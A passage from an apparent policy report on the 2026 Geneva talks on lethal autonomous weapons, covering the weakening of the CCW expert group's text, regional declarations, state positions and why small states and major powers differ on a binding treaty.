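| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Prohibits their use | Keeps restrictions on them |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits their use | Dropped |
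| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons with no lawful use | States "shall refrain" | Dropped |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons that change their own mission | Requires a person for significant changes | Dropped |
| Legal review after major modifications | Recommended | Dropped |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Dropped |
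| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Dropped, after a return in July 2026 |
| Responsibility | Stays with people and states | Stays with people and states |

Brazil's delegate told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version of the rolling text had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability, but the December 2025 version did not. Participants in the January consultation asked for the terms to be restored, and they were back by July, in a paragraph that the ICRC wanted to keep. In den Bosch acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law and tried to keep them in the text by adding explanations, but they were dropped the following night.

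A military that cannot predict how a weapon will behave can hardly know beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, and without traceability, investigators may be unable to work out why the weapon hit a bus. The report contains a softer requirement in place of predictability and traceability. In den Bosch described it as requiring that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances.

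The report also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Human Rights Watch objects to this change, which would matter most away from the battlefield, where human rights law allows police and other security forces to use force only as a last resort. The ICRC fears that these forces will adopt autonomous weapons that target people.

Two restrictions were already missing before the final week. No version from December 2025 onwards contained the ICRC's prohibition on weapons that target people directly, so the Kargu-2 would have remained lawful in principle even under the stronger drafts. The July version had also lost a restriction that the ICRC interprets as limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A Harpy would easily have met that limit. The ICRC was concerned about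 objects that are military only for a time. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be taking children to school by the time a weapon finds it.

Under the report as adopted, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are both autonomous weapons, and both are permissible if their users can obey humanitarian law. Users must exercise control and human judgment, take measures against risks such as bias, and remain responsible for the result. As Panama pointed out, these elements are not binding. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report mostly restated general principles and did not give developers and users the specific guidance they need. It called this "a missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end".

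According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria complained of fundamental changes that "a few delegations" brought at the last minute. Delegations could insist on such changes because the group decides by consensus. The American delegate argued that the group had run out of time on some topics, including the review of modified weapons.

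Treaty supporters still accepted the weakened report. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, Bonnie Docherty had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, because anything weaker would undo their progress. A week later, the organisation judged the much-reduced version a sufficient basis for negotiations. Norway took a similar view but acknowledged that the work of deciding where acceptable autonomy ends "remains ahead of us". Supporters may have sincerely thought the report sufficient, but they also had little choice, since rejecting it would have left them with no agreed text to negotiate from. The November conference then continued the talks without a treaty mandate, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American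 and Russian opposition.

### How many states back the text, and how many a treaty

In September 2025, Brazil delivered the first large joint statement in favour of negotiating from the rolling text. The 42 states behind it considered the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and invited all other parties to agree. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The campaign noted that some states in the group had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

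Automated Decision Research added 26 states to its count in March 2026, when the African Group of CCW parties spoke in favour, and four more at the final session. This brought the total to 76, of which 70 are CCW parties. The count combines individual and joint statements, and a regional group's statement counts for each of its members, so the total includes some governments that did not speak themselves.

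All 76 supported versions discussed between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final cuts, so the figure measures support for a stronger text than the one the group adopted. Several of the most active supporters, including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway, have since endorsed the adopted version as a starting point, but nobody has counted how many of the 76 have done so.

Automated Decision Research also lists 130 states that favour a legally binding instrument. This count includes every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, whether or not it belongs to the CCW or supports the Geneva text. Some of the 76 are not among the 130, because they want negotiations on the text but have not explicitly called for a legal instrument.

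A running total like this can also lag behind changes of government. Argentina put its name to the Protocol VI draft, then abstained on the Assembly's 2025 resolution under a different president. This may partly explain why the campaign counted only 98 supporters of a binding instrument at the November conference.

Support for a legal instrument is less common among the states that speak most often. At the March 2026 session, 26 countries spoke five times or more. Automated Decision Research classifies 13 of them (half) as supporters, 8 as non-supporters and 5 as undeclared. By the count of 130 supporters, about two-thirds of all states support an instrument. Russia spoke most often in March, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more.

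## Regional declarations from Latin America, the Caribbean, Africa and Asia

Many governments that support a treaty rarely speak in Geneva and have stated their position mainly through regional groups. Since 2023, governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have adopted joint texts in favour of a binding instrument. The African Group, through which African states speak jointly in UN bodies, has argued for one in Geneva. Southeast Asia's defence ministers agreed instead on voluntary principles for military AI. All of these texts are political commitments without legal force.

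| Text | Date | Who endorsed it | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | 24 February 2023 | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | "Collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument |
| Ibero-American summit communiqué | 25 March 2023 | Heads of state and government | The same, without "urgent" |
| Caribbean Community declaration | 6 September 2023 | Member states of the Community | "Collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating" a binding instrument |
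| Freetown Communiqué | 18 April 2024 | Representatives of West African states | "Support the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument |
| Southeast Asian statement on AI in defence | 26 February 2025 | Defence ministers | "Promote" responsible use of AI |
| African Group statements in Geneva | March and August–September 2026 | African parties to the CCW | Negotiate from the expert group's text |

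### What governments promised

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), a report by the campaign group Article 36, puts the number of endorsing states at 33, which would be every sovereign state in the region. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch more cautiously say "over 30" in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. Thirteen governments from outside the region, including the United States and Russia, attended as observers.

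The states that endorsed the Belén text agreed that existing law needed strengthening and that people must keep meaningful human control, but left open where negotiations should take place. Eight days earlier, the United States had proposed its voluntary declaration, and the Netherlands had closed a conference on military AI with a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed. The Dutch text included a warning that armed forces slow to adopt AI could fall behind, while the Belén text was about restraint.

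A month later, the heads of state and government of Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra repeated the central commitment in the Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), but dropped the word "urgent". The wider membership may explain this, since Spain and Portugal belong to NATO, but the signatories were also more senior and may have wanted more cautious wording.

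The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which has 15 members, went furthest on the content of a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), its members want to prohibit weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", as well as those that are unpredictable or uncontrollable. This is essentially the ICRC's position. However, the members promised only to "collaborate on endeavours aimed at negotiating", which is weaker than a promise to negotiate, even though CARICOM (2023) presented the declaration as a call for the "urgent pursuit" of a treaty.

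The most direct promise is in the *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the outcome of a meeting of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in Freetown, Sierra Leone. The participants "commit" to supporting urgent negotiations, but the communiqué calls them only "representatives" of member states and does not list the countries. Mali and Niger had voted against the first General Assembly resolution in committee five months earlier and had since announced that they were leaving ECOWAS, so it is doubtful that they took part.

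The African Group called for a binding instrument as early as 2021. In 2026, according to Automated Decision Research, it told the final Geneva session that the draft under discussion that week was "a sufficient foundation for negotiations". Cuts in the last two days of the session later weakened that draft.

African governments are not fully united on regulating autonomous weapons. In allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, gives the result of the October 2026 committee vote as 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Burundi and the Republic of Congo were among those abstaining, and only three African states (Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone) co-sponsored the resolution. The African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for a common African position on AI in 2025, but Hassen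 considers it still unfinished.

The Southeast Asian text is instead about cooperation in AI for defence. The defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted it in Penang, Malaysia (ASEAN, 2025). They "commit" to promoting responsible use, reducing differences in technology between members and encouraging joint expert work. They affirm that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and they recognise a need for safeguards that include "human judgement and control over the use of force". They do not mention autonomous weapons or a treaty.

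### Why Southeast Asia chose voluntary principles

Caribbean and West African governments broadly share a fear that autonomous weapons could reach criminals and terrorists. CARICOM states warned of this in their declaration. *Caribbean Moving Against "Killer Robots"* (Richards, 2023) covered the CARICOM conference at a time when murders were rising in Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas. West African governments, facing arms trafficking and insurgency, expressed the same fear in the Freetown text and thought the weapons might become easy to copy. Governments with this concern have little reason to protect a future arsenal of their own. A treaty would bind states and not gangs, so it would help mainly by restricting manufacture and transfer. In September 2026, the Geneva group deleted its only paragraph on those activities.

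Southeast Asian governments worry more about other states, but they don't all worry about the same ones. The EurAsian Times' *"United Response" To China! ASEAN Nations Meet To Discuss "Way Ahead"* notes that several ASEAN members, particularly the Philippines, have territorial disputes with China. Cambodia and Laos, however, are close to Beijing. Thailand and Cambodia, both ASEAN members, fought each other along their border in July 2025. These different views of the threat make it harder for members to agree on which weapons to give up.

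A government under threat will not necessarily oppose a treaty. The Philippines has one of the sharpest disputes with China and is a military ally of the United States, yet it co-sponsored the Protocol VI draft in Geneva and the UN General Assembly's resolutions in New York. It has worked with partners from other regions to pursue a treaty.

ASEAN also has close military ties to all the powers that resist binding rules. Its defence ministers meet regularly with eight partner countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, through ADMM-Plus. In October 2025, The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025) quoted Malaysia's defence minister on plans for maritime exercises with the United States, China, India and South Korea. The Penang statement includes a request for the ADMM-Plus expert groups to take up AI, and a call for a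 treaty in the same document would have set ASEAN against the partners whose cooperation it was seeking. These ties are only part of the explanation, however, because Latin America also has governments close to Washington and others close to Moscow, and both kinds accepted the Belén text.

ASEAN decides by consensus, so its most reluctant member can limit what any statement says. Consensus weakens a text when members disagree, but it cannot by itself explain the contrast with the other groups, which also produced their texts by general agreement.

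The members' arms industries may be another reason. VOV's *Vietnam initiates cooperation orientation at ADMM Retreat* reports that a Vietnamese general at the Penang meeting thanked foreign defence ministries and companies for attending Vietnam's arms exhibition. But Brazil, which builds and exports military aircraft, leads the largest group of states asking to negotiate in Geneva.

The ministers' interest in acquiring the technology seems to matter more than what their industries sell. They say that their forces already use AI, and they ask for training, joint research and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". A report by the region's defence institutes, published by the Singapore institute RSIS, also lists better battlefield awareness and less risk to soldiers among the benefits of AI, and describes uneven capability among members as a problem to solve. Defence ministers who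 want more of a technology are unlikely to start by proposing a list of bans. In Trinidad, by contrast, the hosts were the Community's agency for crime and security and the attorney general's office.

The statement is poor evidence that Southeast Asia opposes a treaty. No ASEAN member voted against or abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and none abstained on its paragraph about future negotiations. Latin America's declaration was stronger, but Argentina and Nicaragua abstained on the resolution, and Paraguay abstained on the paragraph.

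### The precedent of nuclear-weapon-free zones

One explanation for the regional differences is that states that have already banned a weapon from their territory are more inclined to support bans on new ones. Latin American and Caribbean states banned nuclear weapons in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in 1967 and forbids its members to make, acquire or host them. African states concluded a similar treaty, the Treaty of Pelindaba, in 1996.

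Costa Rica's invitation to the Belén conference on autonomous weapons linked the event to the region's status as a "Zone of Peace" free of nuclear weapons, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). A month earlier, the region's governments had traced that status to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in CELAC's *Declaración de Buenos Aires* (2023), and the Ibero-American leaders also cited the zone. In the Caribbean, Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, described joining disarmament treaties together as a long-standing tradition, according to Jamaica Observer's *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* (2023). Officials may have had other reasons for their positions than the ones they gave.

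The evidence from Africa is thinner. The Freetown text cites Belén, the CARICOM declaration and an African human rights resolution as precedents, but not the Treaty of Pelindaba. Burundi, whose ratification brought that treaty into force in 2009, voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025.

Southeast Asia is the clearest counter-example. Its states signed a nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in Bangkok in 1995. In ADMM-Plus' *Joint Statement by the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting Plus* (2025), issued eight months after the Penang text, the ministers and their partners stressed the importance of respecting the treaty. Australia belongs to a similar zone in the South Pacific, yet it joined the narrow American-led proposals in Geneva.

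The claim is more plausible if it concerns what each region learned from its nuclear-weapon-free zone. In a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. All five eventually ratified the protocol, so Latin American governments could conclude that weaker states can write a rule first and win the major powers' consent later. Southeast Asian governments had less reason to draw that lesson, because none of the five had signed the equivalent protocol to the Bangkok treaty when ASEAN's ministers met in Penang. Four of the five have ratified the protocol to Africa's Pelindaba treaty, and the United States has only signed it.

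This is only a suggestion, because there are so few zones to compare, and a simpler explanation fits almost as well. Most members of these zones gave up weapons that they did not have and had no realistic plan to build. Many Caribbean states would give up just as little by accepting a ban on autonomous weapons. Southeast Asian states would give up more, because armed forces there are already adopting the technology.

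### What the declarations achieve

The declarations have given governments a common vocabulary. The phrases "prohibitions and regulations" and "meaningful human control" both appear in the Belén, Ibero-American, CARICOM and Freetown texts. ICRC's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, a speech to the CARICOM conference, mentions three more 2023 texts from the Americas, by the Organization of American States, the Central American Integration System and the Central American Parliament. A small foreign ministry without a specialist on autonomous weapons could copy its position from any of these texts.

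The wording softened as the coalition grew. In Geneva, 42 states from several regions used their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) to welcome "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This was the chair's compromise wording, which is looser than the "meaningful human control" of the regional texts and helped to unite more governments around one draft.

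Speaking as a group also lets a few diplomats represent many governments. In October 2023, Jamaica addressed the First Committee on behalf of 14 CARICOM members. In Geneva, speaking as a group had its largest effect at the March 2026 session. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a group of African states helped to increase the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text from over 40 to over 70.

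Group statements can also hide disagreement. In April 2026, Mali's ambassador delivered the African Group (2026) statement to the UN Disarmament Commission in New York, aligning the group with Indonesia's statement for the Non-Aligned Movement. Docherty and Wareham list this movement of about 125 states among the groups that have promoted a treaty. But the movement includes every member of ASEAN and also India, which they name in the same article as one of the main opponents of negotiations.

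A shared statement is less useful once the talks turn to individual sentences. According to the United Nations automatic transcript for 31 August 2026, In den Bosch held no general exchange of views, as at previous sessions, and took delegations straight to the disputed paragraphs. Only 30 hours of meeting time remained, and he expected to hold informal consultations on two evenings that week. These arrangements favoured governments with enough lawyers to answer new wording at short notice.

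Many Caribbean states have never joined the CCW and so have no vote in it. A sponsorship programme paid for ten delegates to attend the final session, and the chair hoped that their governments would consider joining. Their absence from the CCW is a practical reason why CARICOM prefers the General Assembly, where its 14 independent members have 14 of the 193 votes.

Regional groups could also act without waiting for a treaty, because many of their members buy weapons from abroad. Hassen proposes that African governments require suppliers to disclose how a system selects its targets and what tests have found. The governments would also reassess the system after every software change.

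## Why states with few autonomous weapons want binding rules

The regional declarations set out what governments agreed to ask for but show little about each member's motives, which are clearer in national statements. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General invited governments to give their views on autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly report from that July reproduces individual submissions from 42 states and Palestine. Only three came from Africa (Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone) and none from a member of the Caribbean Community, so the evidence for the Caribbean comes from speeches and press reports.

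These sources support four explanations. Such states would give up few weapons under a treaty. They expect others to use these weapons against them. They have more influence when law and votes decide an issue than when military strength does. And a few have built a reputation on banning weapons.

### They would give up little

No government writes that it supports a rule because it would have nothing to give up, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect and comes from comparing what each state asks for with what it owns. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in the 1940s and describes itself as an "unarmed democracy", wants to prohibit every autonomous weapon whose critical functions lack meaningful human control. Kiribati, which has no armed forces and would not have to scrap anything to comply, adopted the ICRC's proposal, including a ban on making, owning or using any autonomous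 weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

States with larger forces tend to ask for narrower rules. New Zealand wants binding prohibitions but thinks a blanket ban would not attract broad support, and it accepts that some autonomous weapons "may offer legitimate military benefits". The Philippines, which must plan for a clash with China at sea, does not count air and missile defences as lethal autonomous weapons, because they only respond to attacks already under way. Argentina opposed any measure that would limit a state's right to develop, buy or use autonomous technology. Sweden listed precision and the protection of civilians among the possible advantages of autonomous weapons, and left open what form regulation should take.

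The pattern has exceptions, notably Pakistan, which has a large army and nuclear weapons but would confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, in areas without concentrations of civilians. Having little to give up also does not explain why some states work for binding rules, since they could just as easily stay silent. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference and joined the core group behind the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, so it must have expected some benefit.

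### They expect others to use the weapons against them

Pakistan, Serbia and Sri Lanka make much the same argument about wars between states. An army that sends machines instead of soldiers risks fewer casualties, so its government will find it easier to start a war. The weaker side also loses part of its power to deter, because it can no longer threaten an attacker with heavy loss of life.

Serbia describes itself as a small, neutral country that in 1999 suffered attacks by "similar autonomous weapons systems of only a slightly older generation". The comparison is loose, since the cruise missiles and guided bombs NATO used that year flew to targets people had chosen. Palestine cites experts who describe the occupied territory as a laboratory for weapons that companies then sell worldwide. It wants a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons until a treaty exists, and a definition that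 still covers a weapon if an operator thoughtlessly presses a key after launch.

Pakistan is concerned about the speed of autonomous weapons and warns against removing human control in regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Officials had time to work out what had happened, but they might not have if both sides had let machines handle the response.

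Other governments worry more about criminals than about foreign armies. Costa Rica fears that drug gangs could use autonomous weapons to guard shipments, hold territory and attack police and emergency services, and that hackers could change a weapon's targets. New Zealand considers it "almost certain" that the weapons will spread and that armed groups will eventually obtain them. In July 2023 a Caribbean official, Jones, compared the trend to the rise of privately made firearms, according to the Jamaica Observer (2023). In a declaration adopted that September, Caribbean states called for a treaty that takes account of "internal and domestic security, including law enforcement and border security", according to CARICOM's summary.

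These two fears require different rules. A ban on use would help a state that fears invasion if its stronger neighbours obeyed it, but a state that fears gangs needs manufacturers and exporters to keep the weapons away from criminals. So Fiji wants specific rules against proliferation, Costa Rica wants a treaty to draw on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, and Argentina wants governments to update their export controls to cover software.

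Even a strict treaty might not satisfy this second group. Sri Lanka points out that the technology is relatively easy to acquire, which is a reason to want rules but also to doubt that they would work. Export controls work best on things that few factories can make, but a gang could fit targeting software to a commercial drone. A treaty would probably delay the spread of more capable weapons but not stop crude ones.

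### Law and majority votes give them influence

A weak state has few threats it can use to change a strong state's conduct, but it can point to a legal duty, claim that the strong state is responsible for breaching it, and gather other governments behind the complaint. Singapore's submission calls multilateral institutions and laws "critical for the survival of all States, in particular small States".

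This helps explain why many of these governments want the rules to bind. Norway left open what form most of the text should take, but on the banned weapons it wrote, "For a prohibition to be meaningful, it must take a binding form." Sri Lanka welcomed codes of conduct and political declarations only as a complement to a treaty. Pakistan argued that the CCW's parties would never have needed its existing protocols if it were enough to affirm that humanitarian law applies to all weapons.

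The same reasoning applies to where states negotiate. Fiji wanted negotiations to move to the General Assembly, which it thought could "aim higher, move faster and be more inclusive" than the expert group. Malawi hoped the Assembly would consider starting them in 2024. New Zealand, which still values the Geneva talks, noted that most parties to the CCW are in the global North. Egypt blamed the slow progress in Geneva on the "misguided belief" of some states that they could keep a lasting advantage in the technology.

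Caribbean governments have had particular trouble being heard in Geneva. An official quoted by CaribMagPlus said only four Caribbean states were parties to the CCW and complained that hardly any had attended its talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. In the First Committee in 2025, CARICOM asked for more money for programmes that help small states take part in disarmament work. Australia, China, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Slovenia funded the sponsorship programme that brought ten delegates to Geneva in 2026, according to the chair's opening remarks in a United Nations (2026) transcript. The smallest states therefore relied on larger ones, including one that abstains on the Assembly's resolutions, to pay for their attendance.

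Votes have limits, though. Sweden objected to parallel processes that the key states do not support, arguing that they would not lead to effective regulation. States strongly attached to law do not always demand a treaty, either. Singapore supported prohibitions and limits, but its submission did not ask for them to be binding. Like the Philippines, it preferred to keep working in the expert group. This explanation therefore accounts better for the choice of forum than for the wish for new rules.

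### Some have built a reputation on banning weapons

Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Costa Rica and New Zealand have repeatedly joined campaigns against particular weapons. Diplomats call this tradition humanitarian disarmament because it starts from the harm to people rather than the balance between armies. Austria wrote the first draft of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Ireland hosted the 2008 conference that adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and New Zealand helped lead that process. Austria, Ireland and Mexico were among the main sponsors of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and a Costa Rican ambassador chaired its negotiations.

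This kind of reputation gives a small foreign ministry an audience it would not otherwise have. Austria's conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024 drew more than 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states. They heard a warning that this was the present generation's "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb. Only 20 states, including Austria, had endorsed the chair's summary by the time Austria sent in its submission.

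Such a reputation also creates expectations at home. Twelve days before the conference, Austria's parliament passed an all-party motion urging the government to keep pressing for a treaty, so a minister who dropped the subject would have had to explain why to every party. Sri Lanka also opened its submission by recalling its long record on humanitarian disarmament.

Austria and Ireland are militarily neutral, Costa Rica has no army, and New Zealand is far from any likely invader, so these states gave up little by championing bans on weapons they hardly needed. That makes it hard to tell how much they were motivated by reputation. Reputation probably explains why these few governments do so much of the work of promoting bans, when dozens of others with equally small arsenals only add their names.

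### What a rule is worth to three kinds of state

A simple formula brings the four explanations together. It compares having a rule with having none:

value = pB − C − (1 − p)L + R

Here p is the chance that a state's rivals comply, and B is what the state gains from their restraint. C is the military value it gives up by complying itself, L is the extra loss it suffers if rivals cheat while it obeys, and R is its gain in standing. A state that gives up little by complying has a small C, and one that fears attack has a large B. Governments that want a treaty think p is higher for a legal duty than for a voluntary promise.

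The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the scale has no units.

| Case | p | B | C | L | R | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1.6 |
| Major power | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −4.6 |
| Major power, rivals very likely to comply | 0.95 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −1.45 |
| Exposed middle state | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exposed middle state, rivals likely to comply | 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | +1.9 |

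The small state's expected benefit from restraint is 0.6 × 4, or 2.4. It loses 1 for the weapons it forgoes and 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, for the risk of cheating, and gains 1 for standing, which leaves a net gain of 1.6. It gains from the rule as long as p is above one third.

An exposed middle state such as Finland has a serious army and a dangerous neighbour. It would gain more than the small state from a rule that its neighbour obeyed, but lose more if the neighbour cheated. Its total becomes positive only when p is above about 0.73. Better verification that others comply could move such a state from opposing the rule to supporting it.

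The major power would still refuse. Even if its rivals were certain to comply, it would gain 4 from their restraint and 1 in standing while giving up 6, for a total of −1. Verification cannot change the decision of a state that values its own weapons more than its rivals' restraint and its standing combined. Such a state would accept the rule only if it had to give up less or came to fear its rivals' weapons more. This conclusion depends on setting C at 6. If the major power's C were 4, it would benefit from the same rule once p passed 0.89.

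Governments can also disagree about p because they have different rivals in mind. For a state worried about gangs, p is the chance that arms-producing countries will control their exports, since the gangs won't follow the rules.

Under the formula, some small states could also gain from a treaty that the best-armed countries refuse to join. The small state in the table would be at −2 with p at zero. But a country with no army, like Costa Rica, gives up almost nothing by obeying and is no more exposed than before, so C and L are both close to zero. That leaves pB + R, which cannot be negative. Such a state would keep its standing and gain from the restraint of any arms producers that did join.

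### Whether support is cheap talk

The formula also shows why a sceptic might discount what these governments say. A state can gain standing by calling for a treaty, but it gives up weapons only once a treaty exists and it has joined. While the United States and Russia block a mandate in Geneva, supporters can call for a treaty knowing that they will not soon have to give up any weapons.

Willingness to go ahead without the objectors would be a better test. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* urged states that still value international law to negotiate even if others refused. Governments that followed this advice would have to accept limits that some of their rivals had rejected.

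Some states have backed weapons bans that required them to give up weapons their own armies had planned to use. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined in 2012 and had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. Under the cluster munitions convention, Germany and the United Kingdom each destroyed stocks containing tens of millions of bomblets.

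They did so, however, when a large war in Europe seemed unlikely. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the landmine treaty while it is fighting Russia, but legal experts, the UN and Canada reply that members have no right to do this. Under the treaty, a state at war also cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

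Finland now plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, and *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that it will restart production at home. Shortly before the decision, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo called Russia a long-term threat to Finland and Europe, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026), which says the restocking should finish by 2028. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) describes a wider European return to these mines.

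This reversal mainly harms civilians. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Landmine Monitor figures cited in Global Rift. Writing for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase could reverse decades of humanitarian progress.

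The exposed middle state in the table behaves in much the same way. Because Russia never joined the landmine treaty, p was always zero for Finland, and the treaty was worth R − C − L. While Finns thought a Russian attack unlikely, C and L were small, and standing (R) could outweigh them. With the table's wartime values, the treaty is worth −8. Finland's promise was real when it was made, but it depended on the threat staying low.

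Mines are a close precedent for autonomous weapons because they also attack without anyone choosing the victim. The ICRC and Kiribati want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to include the phrase "presence, proximity or contact", which comes from the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) therefore asks how Finland can call for international limits on military AI while it buys mines.

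Finland could answer that it never asked for that ban. In 2024 it wanted to outlaw only weapons that operate without any human involvement and outside a responsible chain of command, which would not cover a minefield that soldiers laid under orders. It said the instrument could be "either politically or legally binding" and should include the countries that make and use autonomous weapons. In the formula's terms, Finland wanted a low C and a high p. Its position is consistent, but it is weak evidence that Finland would accept a strict treaty without Russia.

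The other four states that left the landmine treaty have also been cautious about autonomous weapons. None of them joined the 42 states behind the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS*, though Finland did. In the First Committee that autumn, Latvia and Lithuania abstained on the paragraph about future negotiations, and Poland abstained on the whole resolution. If expressing support had no consequences, these governments could have done so as easily as any others. They seem to have considered what they might lose under a future treaty, which suggests that other governments' support is also somewhat informative.

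Norway is the only NATO member bordering Russia that has not left the landmine treaty. It hosted the final negotiations on that treaty and the signing of the cluster munitions convention, and it says it would support a binding ban on some autonomous weapons. Its reputation on disarmament may have made leaving harder than it was for Finland or Poland. Geography may also explain the decision, since Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, where an invading army would have few roads to use.

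## Why the United States, Russia, China and India resist

By the formula in the previous section, a major power refuses a rule when its own weapons matter more to it than its rivals' restraint. Governments seldom admit this, so it helps to compare their stated reasons with what their armed forces buy and use.

The four major powers resist to different degrees. In the First Committee on 29 October 2026, the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). India was not among the five opponents and had voted yes a year earlier. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, counts only about a dozen states against a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (quoted in Edwards, *US will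 say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

### The United States

The United States opposed a treaty before it began voting against the General Assembly's resolutions. In 2023 its delegate supported the first resolution but told the First Committee that "the time is not right" to negotiate a binding instrument. The delegate also opposed any parallel process that would weaken the CCW's central role (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023). Earlier that year the State Department had given Breaking Defense (2023) the same answer, citing basic disagreements among states. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, the United States linked governments' different hopes for the talks to their failure to agree on what kind of weapon they were discussing.

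The lack of a definition largely stopped being an obstacle in September 2026, when the expert group settled on one that the American delegate praised. Two months later the United States still opposed treaty negotiations, so the lack of a definition cannot have been its main objection, though it may have been a reason to wait.

The United States gave other reasons in its working paper of 4 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and it preferred a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Voluntary texts do have these advantages, but the United States proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted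 a draft protocol ready for the parties' 2027 meeting. Ratification might then have taken years, but a government that wanted rules quickly would probably not have proposed the slower timetable.

The seven countries answered that states should settle their remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussion. The conference compromised by giving the experts two years and asking them to recommend whether the result should be binding. The United States therefore accepted less than it had asked for, but in 2028 it could again refuse anything it had conceded.

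In 2025 the United States changed its attitude to UN discussion of military AI. It explained its position most fully when it voted against the separate Dutch and South Korean resolution on the subject. According to the automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", and thought that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

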